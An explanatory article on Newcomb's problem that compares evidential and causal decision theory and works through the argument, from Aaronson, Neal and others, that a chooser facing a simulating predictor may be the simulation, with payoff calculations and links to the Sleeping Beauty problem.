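# Newcomb's Problem When the Predictor Simulates You: Uncertainty About Being the Simulation

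## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and self-locating belief

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. A predictor has forecast whether you will take one box or two, and has already filled one of the boxes or left it empty according to that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Most of the writing on it since then concerns a dispute over whether to judge a choice by what it would cause or by what it would be evidence for. A smaller literature considers how the predictor makes its forecast. If it runs a simulation of you that cannot tell itself from the original, perhaps you should allow for the possibility that you are the simulation. Some writers hold that this changes which choice is rational.

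### The boxes and the two arguments

Gardner's March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's restatement of the case. One box contains $1,000. The other contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). The predictor put the million in the second box if he forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that you would take both. You know these rules, he knows that you know them, and his record of predicting you and other people is excellent. Nozick suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to test a theory of terrestrial psychology, or as God. Writers now usually make the $1,000 box transparent and the other opaque, which doesn't change the reasoning.

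| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The expected-utility argument supports taking one box, because the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get the million if you take one box and only $1,000 if you take both. The dominance argument supports taking both, because the million is either already in the box or not, and in each case taking both leaves you $1,000 better off.

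Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, Nozick counted 89 for one-boxing and 37 for two-boxing. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or thought the set-up was impossible. Professional philosophers leaned slightly the other way in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, with 39.0% choosing two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

On both theories, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use as weights.

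Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world conditional on your doing the act:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Sᵢ are the possible states, and u is the value of the outcome that the act and the state produce.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several formulations, which mostly agree in their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the one that David Lewis published in 1981:

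U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × u(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. The probability P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on A, so even if your act is excellent evidence about which hypothesis is true, it doesn't change the probabilities used in the formula.

To apply the formulas, let r be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who one-box as for people who two-box, and measure value in dollars. EDT then gives:

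- one-boxing: r × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000, which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

| Accuracy r | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
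| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Only two dependency hypotheses matter for CDT: the million is in the box whatever you do, or the box is empty whatever you do. Let q be your credence (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the first. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and the difference does not depend on r. CDT therefore favours two-boxing at any accuracy, including perfect accuracy.

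Nozick used a case with the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but an easier verdict, to explain why someone might set aside evidence as good as the predictor's record. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died of an inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. If he takes up baseball for that reason, Nozick thought, his reasoning is "perfectly wild", because the choice cannot alter who his father was. However, the man's preference for scholarship is already evidence of the gene, whatever he goes on to choose, so switching to baseball may tell him nothing further, and in that case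 EDT gives him no reason to switch. The example still illustrates the core principle of CDT, that choice should be guided by an act's influence on the world rather than by mere correlation.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives this argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or contains the million. You already know what she would advise, so you may as well follow that advice even if no such friend exists.

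One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who one-boxed in the past went home with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxed went home with $1,000. Causal theorists reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. On their view, the successful one-boxers could have taken $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000, while the two-boxers who got $1,000 would have got nothing by one-boxing. The two sides disagree about whether to compare the acts on the assumption that the contents of the box stay the same. Each side's answer is consistent, and philosophers have not settled the dispute after more than fifty years.

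### The view from before the prediction

Suppose the predictor will examine you tomorrow, and you can settle tonight how you will choose when the boxes arrive. If you settle on one-boxing, the predictor will foresee it and fill the box. Tonight's decision helps cause the prediction, so even CDT, applied tonight, favours one-boxing. Causal theorists can accept the odd result, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

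A policy is a rule for choosing that you could adopt beforehand, and it may involve chance, such as one-boxing with probability p. The best advance plan is the policy with the highest expected value as judged before the problem begins, counting the policy's effect on the prediction. Decision theorists call it the *ex ante* optimal policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out a case in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. A policy of one-boxing is then worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000. To include the policies in between, let the chance of a full box rise in a straight line from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. The value of the policy is

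1,000,000 × (0.25 + 0.5p) + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 251,000 + 499,000p

which climbs all the way to p = 1, so certain one-boxing beats any mixture. For a general accuracy r, moving from p = 0 to p = 1 adds 1,000,000 × (2r − 1) − 1,000, and that amount is positive exactly when r exceeds 0.5005. The cutoff is the same as EDT's because you learn nothing between the planning and the choosing that bears on what is in the box.

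If the predictor reads your DNA at birth, no plan you make as an adult can cause the forecast. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT therefore favours two-boxing even as a plan, at any point after your birth. They instead judge policies evidentially, by asking what to expect given that you have the policy. By that standard, one-boxing is the best advance plan whenever policy and forecast are correlated closely enough, whether or not one causes the other. Some of Gardner's correspondents had already thought that timing mattered. They would do their best to settle on one-boxing if the predictor made his forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both boxes if he had made it earlier.

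### Self-locating belief and Sleeping Beauty

So far the uncertainty has been about what the world is like, such as whether there is a million in the box. A person can also know the facts about a world and be uncertain about who or where they are in it. In John Perry's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and he can learn every fact in both without learning that he is Lingens or that he is in that library. He lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when you are within a world. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) stresses how difficult it is to assign credences to hypotheses about what the world is like and hypotheses about your place in it at the same time, especially when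 the possible worlds contain different numbers of people.

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. What should her credence be that the coin landed Heads?

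One answer is 1/2. Beauty was sure beforehand that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and thus no reason to change her mind. David Lewis defended this answer in a 2001 reply to Elga.

Elga's answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow Heads. He also argues for 1/3 without appealing to repetition. If Beauty learns that the coin landed Tails, she should give Monday and Tuesday equal credence, because they would feel exactly alike to her. If she learns instead that it is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the fair coin after Monday's waking, which happens however the coin lands. So Heads-and-Monday, Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday are equally likely, and each gets 1/3.

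| Beauty's situation | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both answers face an objection. Elga concedes that Beauty receives no new information, yet her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and she could foresee this change with certainty. That conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that someone who is certain what she will believe tomorrow, with no new information and no mental lapse in between, should believe it today. Elga accepts the conflict and explains the change by saying that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to the coin. The objection to the halfer's answer arises when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credences of 1/2 in Heads on Monday and 1/4 in Tails on Monday then scale up to 2/3 and 1/3, leaving her 2/3 confident of Heads for a fair coin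 that may not have been tossed yet.

Both answers generalise to rules for any problem in which several choosers share your situation, with each of Beauty's wakings counting as one chooser. Thirding weights each possible situation by the expected number of choosers in it:

P(s) = N(s) / Σ N(s′)

where N(s) is the expected number of choosers in situation s and the sum runs over every situation you might be in. Each of Beauty's three situations has an expected number of 1/2, hence the equal thirds. Halfing keeps the prior probability of every world that contains at least one chooser in your situation, then divides it equally among the choosers there. Under both rules you discard any world in which nobody is in your situation. Thirding also goes by the name of the self-indication assumption, and halfing is a version of the self-sampling assumption.

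The names "thirding" and "halfing" come from Beauty's coin and can mislead. If Tails meant 1,000 wakings, thirding would put the probability of Heads at 1/1,001, while halfing would leave it at 1/2. Critics of thirding dislike this sensitivity to numbers, since it seems to let a philosopher grow confident in a theory merely because the theory implies more people. Carlsmith, who prefers the self-indication assumption, thinks this consequence may be worth accepting. The choice between the rules matters for Newcomb's problem when some worlds contain a simulated chooser and others do not.

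### How a predictor might work

Newcomb's story leaves open how the predictor gets his forecasts right. He might use statistics on people like you. If nine in ten graduates of your philosophy department two-box, he can forecast two-boxing for all of them and be right nine times in ten without examining anybody. That record gives you no reason to one-box, even on EDT, because if you know that he looks only at the department, your choice is no evidence about the box. The r in EDT's formula has to be the accuracy you should expect given everything you already know about yourself. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, made the related complaint that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare one person's two options.

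Alternatively, the predictor might read your dispositions. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans your brain the night before, when you have not yet heard of the boxes. Your brain state is then a common cause of the forecast and the choice, which can match very closely.

The predictor might instead run a simulation. He makes a copy of you, lets it deliberate in front of simulated boxes, and fills the real opaque box according to its choice. There are then two choosers, and only the real one receives the money. If the copy has your memories and the same view of the boxes, it will believe, as you do, that it is a person about to win some money. You may then be unable to tell which chooser you are, just as Beauty cannot tell Monday from Tuesday.

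## The argument that you may be the simulation

CDT recommends two-boxing because nothing you do now can affect what is in the opaque box. That is true of the real chooser, but not of the simulated chooser, whose decision settles whether the predictor fills the real box. If you cannot tell which of the two you are, you cannot be sure that your choice has no effect on the million. Several writers have concluded that CDT, applied with this in mind, recommends one-boxing. Their argument has five premises:

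1. The predictor forecasts your choice by running a simulation of you, and fills the real opaque box only if the simulated chooser one-boxes.
2. The simulated chooser has the same evidence as the real one, including the same memories and the same view of two boxes.
3. The simulated chooser deliberates as you do.
4. You should therefore give some credence q to being the simulated chooser.
5. Whichever chooser you are, you care how much money the real chooser receives.

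Therefore, unless q is tiny, CDT recommends one-boxing.

The argument involves no backward causation, because the simulated chooser decides first, the predictor then fills the box or leaves it empty, and the real chooser decides last. The only unusual feature is that you don't know which of the two decisions you are making.

The evidence the two choosers share must include their surroundings. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) observes that a choice might depend on whether someone's pencil lead breaks during a calculation, so a predictor who wants near-perfect forecasts must simulate the room as well as the brain. The simulation must also have experiences, because if simulations had none, you could tell from your own experiences that you were real. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. The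 third premise is needed because your reasoning might also reveal which chooser you are if the simulation thought differently from you.

### Lewis, Aaronson and Neal

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) described nearly all of this set-up without concluding that he might be the simulation. He called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To find out whether Lewis will take his thousand dollars, the predictor puts a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could choose before him, after him or at the same time, provided that his choice did not influence it.

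Lewis used replicas to connect Newcomb's problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two separated people must each decide whether to cooperate. In his version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Your fellow prisoner is then a rough replica of you. The match can be very rough, because under EDT you should decline the thousand once you think the replica's choice is more than 50.05% reliable as a guide to yours.

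Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the replica was, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. That reasoning assumes that he is the original. An atom-for-atom duplicate of Lewis would assume this just as confidently, and it would be wrong about what its choice affects. Neal finds it strange that the idea of a detailed simulation came up several times in the literature, including in Lewis's paper, without anyone noticing that you might not know whether you were the simulation.

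John Leslie (1991) also thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points, but Leslie took those points in another direction. Suppose that an exact double of you lives in another half of the universe and throws a stone whenever you do. You can then throw a stone here to make sure that a bird dies there. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. A one-boxer who reasons this way believes that a single choice settles both the prediction and the act. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, by contrast, you influence either the prediction or the real chooser's act, never both, and you don't know which.

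In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered the argument as a way to one-box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He then imagined a chooser whose mind wanders from the boxes to a summer camp counsellor and some candy bars hidden under a bed. The chooser counts the letters in three of the names and words that come to mind, gets 27, and decides to take one box because 27 is odd. A predictor who can foresee that choice must be able to follow the whole train of thought. Aaronson concluded that such a predictor is running a copy of you, and asked how you could know that you were not the copy, since pinching yourself to check is something the copy would do too.

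Aaronson returned to the idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay on free will. He describes the flesh-and-blood chooser and the simulated one as separate entities with common interests, and asks who is to say that you are not the simulation. He dates the idea to about 2002 and says that Neal independently had similar ideas.

Neal wrote a paper on the subject in the 1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. His first published statement came in a discussion of the dangers of fantastic thought experiments. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that people accept a fantastic assumption, such as a near-perfect predictor of human choices, and then keep reasoning from everyday premises that the assumption undermines. In Newcomb's problem, the everyday premise is that you are the person in front of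 the real boxes. If that premise were secure, he would have found the case for two-boxing convincing.

Neal also used the simulation to answer the argument about a friend who can see into the boxes and would always advise you to take both. He replied that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there at all, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise you to take only the opaque box. But a friend who knew she was beside the real chooser should still advise taking both, because the contents of the real box are already fixed. She should advise taking only the opaque box if she knew she was advising the simulation and wanted the real chooser to do well. The two-boxer's argument depended on your knowing her advice without hearing it, and you cannot know it if you don't know which chooser she would be advising.

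### The CDT calculation

Neal (2026) works out the argument in full. His table shows how much the real chooser receives, depending on whether you are the real chooser or the simulation, what you choose, and what the other chooser does.

| Your situation | You one-box | You two-box | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are real; the simulated chooser one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
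| You are real; the simulated chooser two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| You are simulated; the real chooser one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| You are simulated; the real chooser two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Without the simulation, two-boxing is better in every possible state. With it, two-boxing is better only in the two states where you are real, and one-boxing is better in the other two. Neither choice dominates, so under CDT you have to weigh the states by their probabilities.

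Each row of the table corresponds to one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The last column shows that the gain from one-boxing depends on which chooser you are but not on what the other chooser does. You therefore need only one probability, the credence q from the fourth premise that you are the simulated chooser. (In the ordinary CDT calculation, q was a credence about the contents of the box.) Then:

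U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = q × 1,000,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,001,000q − 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when q, your probability of being the simulation, is greater than 1/1001. The threshold is low because one-boxing gains a million dollars if you are the simulation and costs only a thousand if you are not. At q = 1/2 the advantage of one-boxing is $499,500, the figure that both Neal and Cooper and colleagues give. Neal uses one half because there are two choosers and nothing you know makes you more likely to be one than the other. Other forecasting methods justify other values of q, but for most of them q would have to be very small before CDT recommended two-boxing again.

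Neal sets aside the further possibility that you are a simulation with no real chooser behind it and no money at stake, though he admits it would be significant in reality. This possibility doesn't affect the comparison between the two acts for someone who cares only about what a real chooser receives, because neither act achieves anything in that case. The comparison depends on how the remaining probability divides between being the real chooser and being a simulation that decides what a real chooser gets.

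A causal theorist could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, you know that the predictor has already filled the box, and Lewis's definition specifies that nothing you can do now affects whether you get the million. Someone who may be the simulation knows neither of these things. Neal accepts that the problem may be defined in a way that excludes his case, but he thinks such a definition also excludes any human chooser facing a near-perfect predictor, because he sees no way for the predictor to be that accurate without simulating the chooser. Without the claim that such accuracy requires simulation, the calculation shows only that CDT recommends one-boxing when you know that the predictor uses a simulation.

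### The EDT calculation

EDT already favoured one-boxing, so the simulation doesn't reverse its advice. It does change the size of the advantage. Let R be the probability that the other chooser does what you do, whichever of the two you are, and suppose again that you are equally likely to be either. If you one-box, the four rows of the table, from top to bottom, have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2. The value of one-boxing is therefore:

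V(one-boxing) = (R/2) × 1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 0 + (R/2) × 1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 1,001,000
= 1,000,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R)/2

If you two-box, the other chooser probably two-boxes as well, and the probabilities swap:

V(two-boxing) = ((1 − R)/2) × 1,001,000 + (R/2) × 1,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 0 + (R/2) × 1,000
= 1,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R)/2

The difference between the two is $999,000 × R in favor of one-boxing. This advantage is positive for any R above zero, whereas in the ordinary problem one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT only if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

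| R | EDT advantage of one-boxing, ordinary problem | EDT advantage, simulation | CDT advantage, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$1,000 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 0.75 | $499,000 | $749,250 | $499,500 |
| 0.95 | $899,000 | $949,050 | $499,500 |
| 1 | $999,000 | $999,000 | $499,500 |

With a perfect simulation, the advantage of one-boxing is twice as large on EDT as on CDT. Neal explains that CDT counts only what your own choice brings about. There are two choosers, and if each adds $499,500 on average by one-boxing, together they add $999,000. EDT also counts part of the other chooser's contribution, because your one-boxing is evidence that the other chooser one-boxes too. Choosing one box rather than two changes the probability that the other chooser one-boxes from 1 − R to R, so EDT adds (2R − 1) × 499,500. Adding your own 499,500 gives 999,000R again. At R = 0.5, your choice is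 no evidence about the other chooser, and the two theories give the same advantage.

All these figures assume that the predictor goes wrong only when the real and simulated choosers decide differently. Neal doubts that a simulation could be good enough to leave you unsure who you were and yet match your choice only 70% of the time. He suggests that a simulation-based predictor with a mediocre record might instead have a careless assistant, who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after a faultless simulation. His formula doesn't cover that case, but it is easy to work out. Suppose that the two choosers always decide alike and the assistant follows instructions with probability R. If you are the simulation, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 1 − R to R, which is worth (2R − 1) × 1,000,000. If you are real, it costs $1,000 as before. At q = 1/2 the CDT advantage is then

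½ × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 1,000,000R − 500,500

which is positive when R is above 0.5005. That is EDT's cutoff in the ordinary problem. When the errors come from the assistant, then, CDT does become sensitive to the predictor's accuracy, and it changes its advice at the same point as EDT.

Neal thinks people find one-boxing attractive mainly when they imagine a predictor who is almost never wrong. If only a simulation could be that accurate, CDT recommends one-boxing in exactly those cases, so the intuition no longer counts against CDT. Where the predictor relies on statistics about people like you, Neal recommends two-boxing. He does not offer the simulation argument as a defence of EDT.

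### A simulated chooser with no stake in the outcome

The simulated chooser receives none of the money, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it decides. Aaronson dealt with this in a reply to one of his readers by stipulating that your goal, even if you are the simulation, is to maximise the earnings of the real you. The argument fails without some such stipulation, because a chooser who knew it was the simulation might see no reason to make the real chooser richer.

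If you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference to what happens to you. So if you care only about yourself, the one now deliberating, you should decide as though you were real. Neal accepts that EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two, as they usually do.

Between complete indifference and complete concern there is a break-even point. Let c be the value that a simulated chooser places on a dollar going to the real chooser, where c = 1 means that it cares as much as the real chooser does and c = 0 means that it doesn't care at all. The advantage of one-boxing on CDT becomes

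q × c × 1,000,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000

which is positive when c is greater than (1 − q)/(1,000q). At q = 1/2, c has to be above 0.001. A simulated chooser who would give up a dollar of its own to get the real chooser a little under a thousand dollars cares enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. The lower q is, the more concern the argument needs, and at q = 1/1001 it needs c to be 1.

In 2006 Neal suggested two sources for this concern. The simulated chooser might feel sympathy for the real one, or you might have intended all along to give the money to a worthy cause. The charitable version is safer because it doesn't require sympathy between copies. Someone who wants a million dollars to reach a hospital wants that whether they are the real chooser or the simulated one, so c is 1.

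By 2026 Neal was arguing that the selfish alternative is barely coherent. The real chooser resembles the simulated one almost perfectly, so a simulated chooser with no concern for the real one must care about "me" in a way that doesn't depend on resemblance. But Neal says that who I am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares about "me" this narrowly would have no reason to care about their own future self either. Every decision has its effects in the future, so this kind of egoism would give nobody a reason to do anything.

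An egoist can reply that your future self will grow out of you, remembering what you are doing now and living with the results, whereas the real chooser doesn't grow out of the simulated one. Both grew out of the person the predictor examined and have been separate since. Someone can coherently care about their own continuation and not about other branches from the same past, as people with identical twins sometimes do. Neal also says that indifference would be bizarre because you are never sure that you aren't the real chooser. But being unsure whether you will receive some money is not the same as caring about the person who receives it if you don't. His arguments make indifference look odd without showing that it is incoherent. With q at one half, though, the case for one-boxing requires you to care about the real chooser only a thousandth as much as you care about yourself, and few people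 would care less than that about someone who shares all their memories.

### Selfish and altruistic copies

Two identical copies can still want different things if they are selfish, because each wants everything to go to "me", and "me" refers to a different copy in each case. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. The nationalists would describe their preferences in the same words, but "my country" refers to a different country for each of them.

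Armstrong shows how much this matters by offering Sleeping Beauty, each time she wakes, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. Suppose she cares about the total wellbeing of all her wakings, or about a cause to which every waking contributes its winnings. If she pays x pounds for each coupon, she gains 1 − x twice after Tails and loses x once after Heads. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If she instead cares about the average wellbeing of her wakings, her expected gain is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay no more than 50p.

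The most a selfish Beauty would pay depends on what she counts as herself. Armstrong discusses a variant in which the experimenters create one person after Heads and two after Tails. If physical continuity makes you who you are, a Heads world that contains the other copy instead of you is worth nothing to you. This halves the weight of the loss after Heads, and also means that you count only your own gain after Tails, so the most you would pay is again two thirds of a pound. If your psychology makes you who you are, you care about whichever copy exists after Heads, since that copy has your mind, and the most you would pay is 50p. You would expect these prices from someone with a credence of 2/3 or 1/2 in Tails, but Armstrong derives them from what Beauty cares about, without deciding which credence is correct.

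His anthropic decision theory is a rule for choosing without such credences. It relies on what he calls a linking, a restriction on the combinations of choices that two people could make, such as "We will both choose the same." A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the two people to make it true. Someone who follows the theory accepts any self-confirming linking that the other person would also accept, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given that linking. They calculate expected utility using the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds.

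Armstrong's examples come from Sleeping Beauty and similar puzzles, but the rule also applies to a predictor who runs a simulation. The real and simulated choosers can both accept that they will choose alike. If they do, the real chooser receives $1,000,000 if both one-box and $1,000 if both two-box. Altruistic choosers prefer the first outcome, whether they count the total or the average. Selfish choosers prefer it too, because each might be the one who gets paid, and a chooser who doesn't get paid loses nothing by one-boxing. So on Armstrong's theory, the simulated chooser doesn't have to care about the real one to prefer one-boxing.

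A defender of CDT cannot use this result. Armstrong says causal decision theorists will not cooperate in such cases because one person's decision has no causal effect on the other's. He also says his own theory resembles EDT more than CDT. A selfish causal theorist will point out that if she is real, the simulated chooser has already decided, and she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

### Simulated money

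In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will posted on his blog, one reader asked what the simulated chooser finds when it opens the box. Another asked why the predictor would not end the simulation once he had learned what he needed to know. If he ends it at the moment of choice, the simulated chooser never has any money to enjoy, and the break-even value of c is the one already given. If he lets the simulation continue, a simulated dollar might be worth as much to the simulated chooser as a real dollar is to the real one.

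The answer then depends on how the predictor fills the simulated boxes. Suppose he fills the simulated opaque box before the simulated chooser acts. He needs the simulation to make his forecast, so at this point he might leave the box empty or toss a coin. Two-boxing then brings the simulated chooser an extra simulated $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. A selfish chooser is $1,000 better off taking both boxes in either role, so CDT recommends two-boxing at every value of q. A chooser with some concern for the real one must weigh that $1,000 against the real chooser's $1 million. At q = 1/2, the break-even value of c doubles from 0.001 to 0.002.

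The predictor could also wait. A reader of Aaronson's 2005 post pointed out that nobody inside a simulation can rely on the boxes being physically fixed, because whoever runs it can watch the choice and only then decide what the opaque box contains. If the predictor fills the simulated box to match the choice, one-boxing earns the simulated chooser a simulated million and two-boxing earns it $1,000. Selfishness then favours one-boxing, and the real chooser's interests no longer matter to the argument. You don't have to be confident that the predictor works this way. Let w be your credence that, if you are the simulation, he fills the simulated box to match your choice, and suppose that otherwise he fixes its contents in advance. For a completely selfish chooser at q = 1/2, the CDT advantage of one-boxing is

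½ × (1,000,000w − 1,000) − ½ × 1,000 = 500,000w − 1,000

which is positive once w is above 0.002.

Aaronson told the reader that this was a subtle category mistake. You are trying to maximise the real chooser's earnings, and the real boxes obey ordinary physical laws, so you should reason as if the simulated boxes did too. That answers a chooser who shares the goal he stipulated, but a selfish chooser has to form an opinion about what the predictor does with simulated money.

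## Which predictions create the uncertainty

The simulation argument works only if the predictor forecasts your choice by running a simulation that you might be. Many predictors don't work that way. Even if a predictor runs a simulation, it might have no experiences, or be so crude that you could tell you weren't it. In either case you would know that you were the real chooser, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing.

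### Predictors that use statistics

A predictor can forecast your choice without simulating you, by sorting people into categories and looking up how each category usually chooses. Neal says that you should take both boxes when facing such a predictor, and he tries to show that one could exist. The main obstacle is that you may already know how people in your category choose, as in the case of the philosophy department. Neal therefore imagines a philosophy student who has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what other philosophy students think about Newcomb's problem. If she considers herself typical of philosophy students, her choice is evidence of how they choose, and so of what the predictor forecast. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, her choice is much weaker evidence.

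In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. He fills every opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and otherwise he leaves every box empty. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you have no idea which. If you see yourself as typical, your one-boxing is evidence that one-boxers are the majority. The probability that your box is full, given that you one-box, is

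(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the probability that it is empty, given that you two-box, is also 0.8. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, while CDT recommends two-boxing as usual. But one-boxers can no longer point out that they go home richer. Everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich only because each takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority would do.

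Neal extends this verdict to predictors who use categories to make individual forecasts. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps their approach to Newcomb's problem. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 80% of the townspeople, and might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the forecast, you would see that two-boxing was better, whatever the connection. He concludes that two-boxing must also be better when you don't know the connection.

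The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects an argument of this kind. Your choice is a symptom of what is in the box before you learn about the connection, but not afterwards. Ahmed says choosing before and choosing after are different problems that may have different answers, and that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. This is the old dispute between the two theories, and self-locating belief does not help settle it.

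A statistical predictor can leave you unsure of your position in one respect. To collect his statistics, Neal's predictor has to run trials on people who believe they are facing the real problem. You might be one of those people, and your choice might help determine what goes into strangers' boxes. But Neal stipulates that participants care only about their own winnings. A participant who wanted the strangers to get rich would have some reason to one-box, though their choice would be only one of many in the sample.

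### Near-perfect predictors

Adding more categories improves the forecasts only up to a point. Once the predictor measures the strength of individual connections between neurons, nobody in his records will be similar enough to you to provide a useful statistic. Neal argues that the predictor could use such detail only by knowing how brains work and simulating your future thoughts. Neal thinks an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 requires such a simulation, because some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory while deliberating. Aaronson also thinks that such a predictor must be running a copy of you, and he calls the prediction problem "you-complete", a play on the jargon of computational complexity theory.

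It is more plausible that a predictor would need to simulate people who are undecided than people who made up their minds long ago. A predictor doesn't need a simulation to predict someone who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, his comments on an essay by Carlsmith, the decision theorist Nate Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron who cannot foresee what you would draw on a whiteboard but easily foresees whether you will one-box. That choice may depend on only a small part of your mind, which Soares calls your decision algorithm. He adds that for people who are still wavering, the choice depends on much more of the mind, including their personality and the arguments they have just heard. Omicron's method would therefore work best on people with settled views.

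However, people with settled views may know that they have them. If you have always favoured two-boxing and know that the predictor relies on this, you can infer that the opaque box is empty. A committed one-boxer can likewise infer that it is full. In both cases your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The two theories therefore disagree only if you can't infer the prediction from your own history, and Neal's claim is strongest for people in that position.

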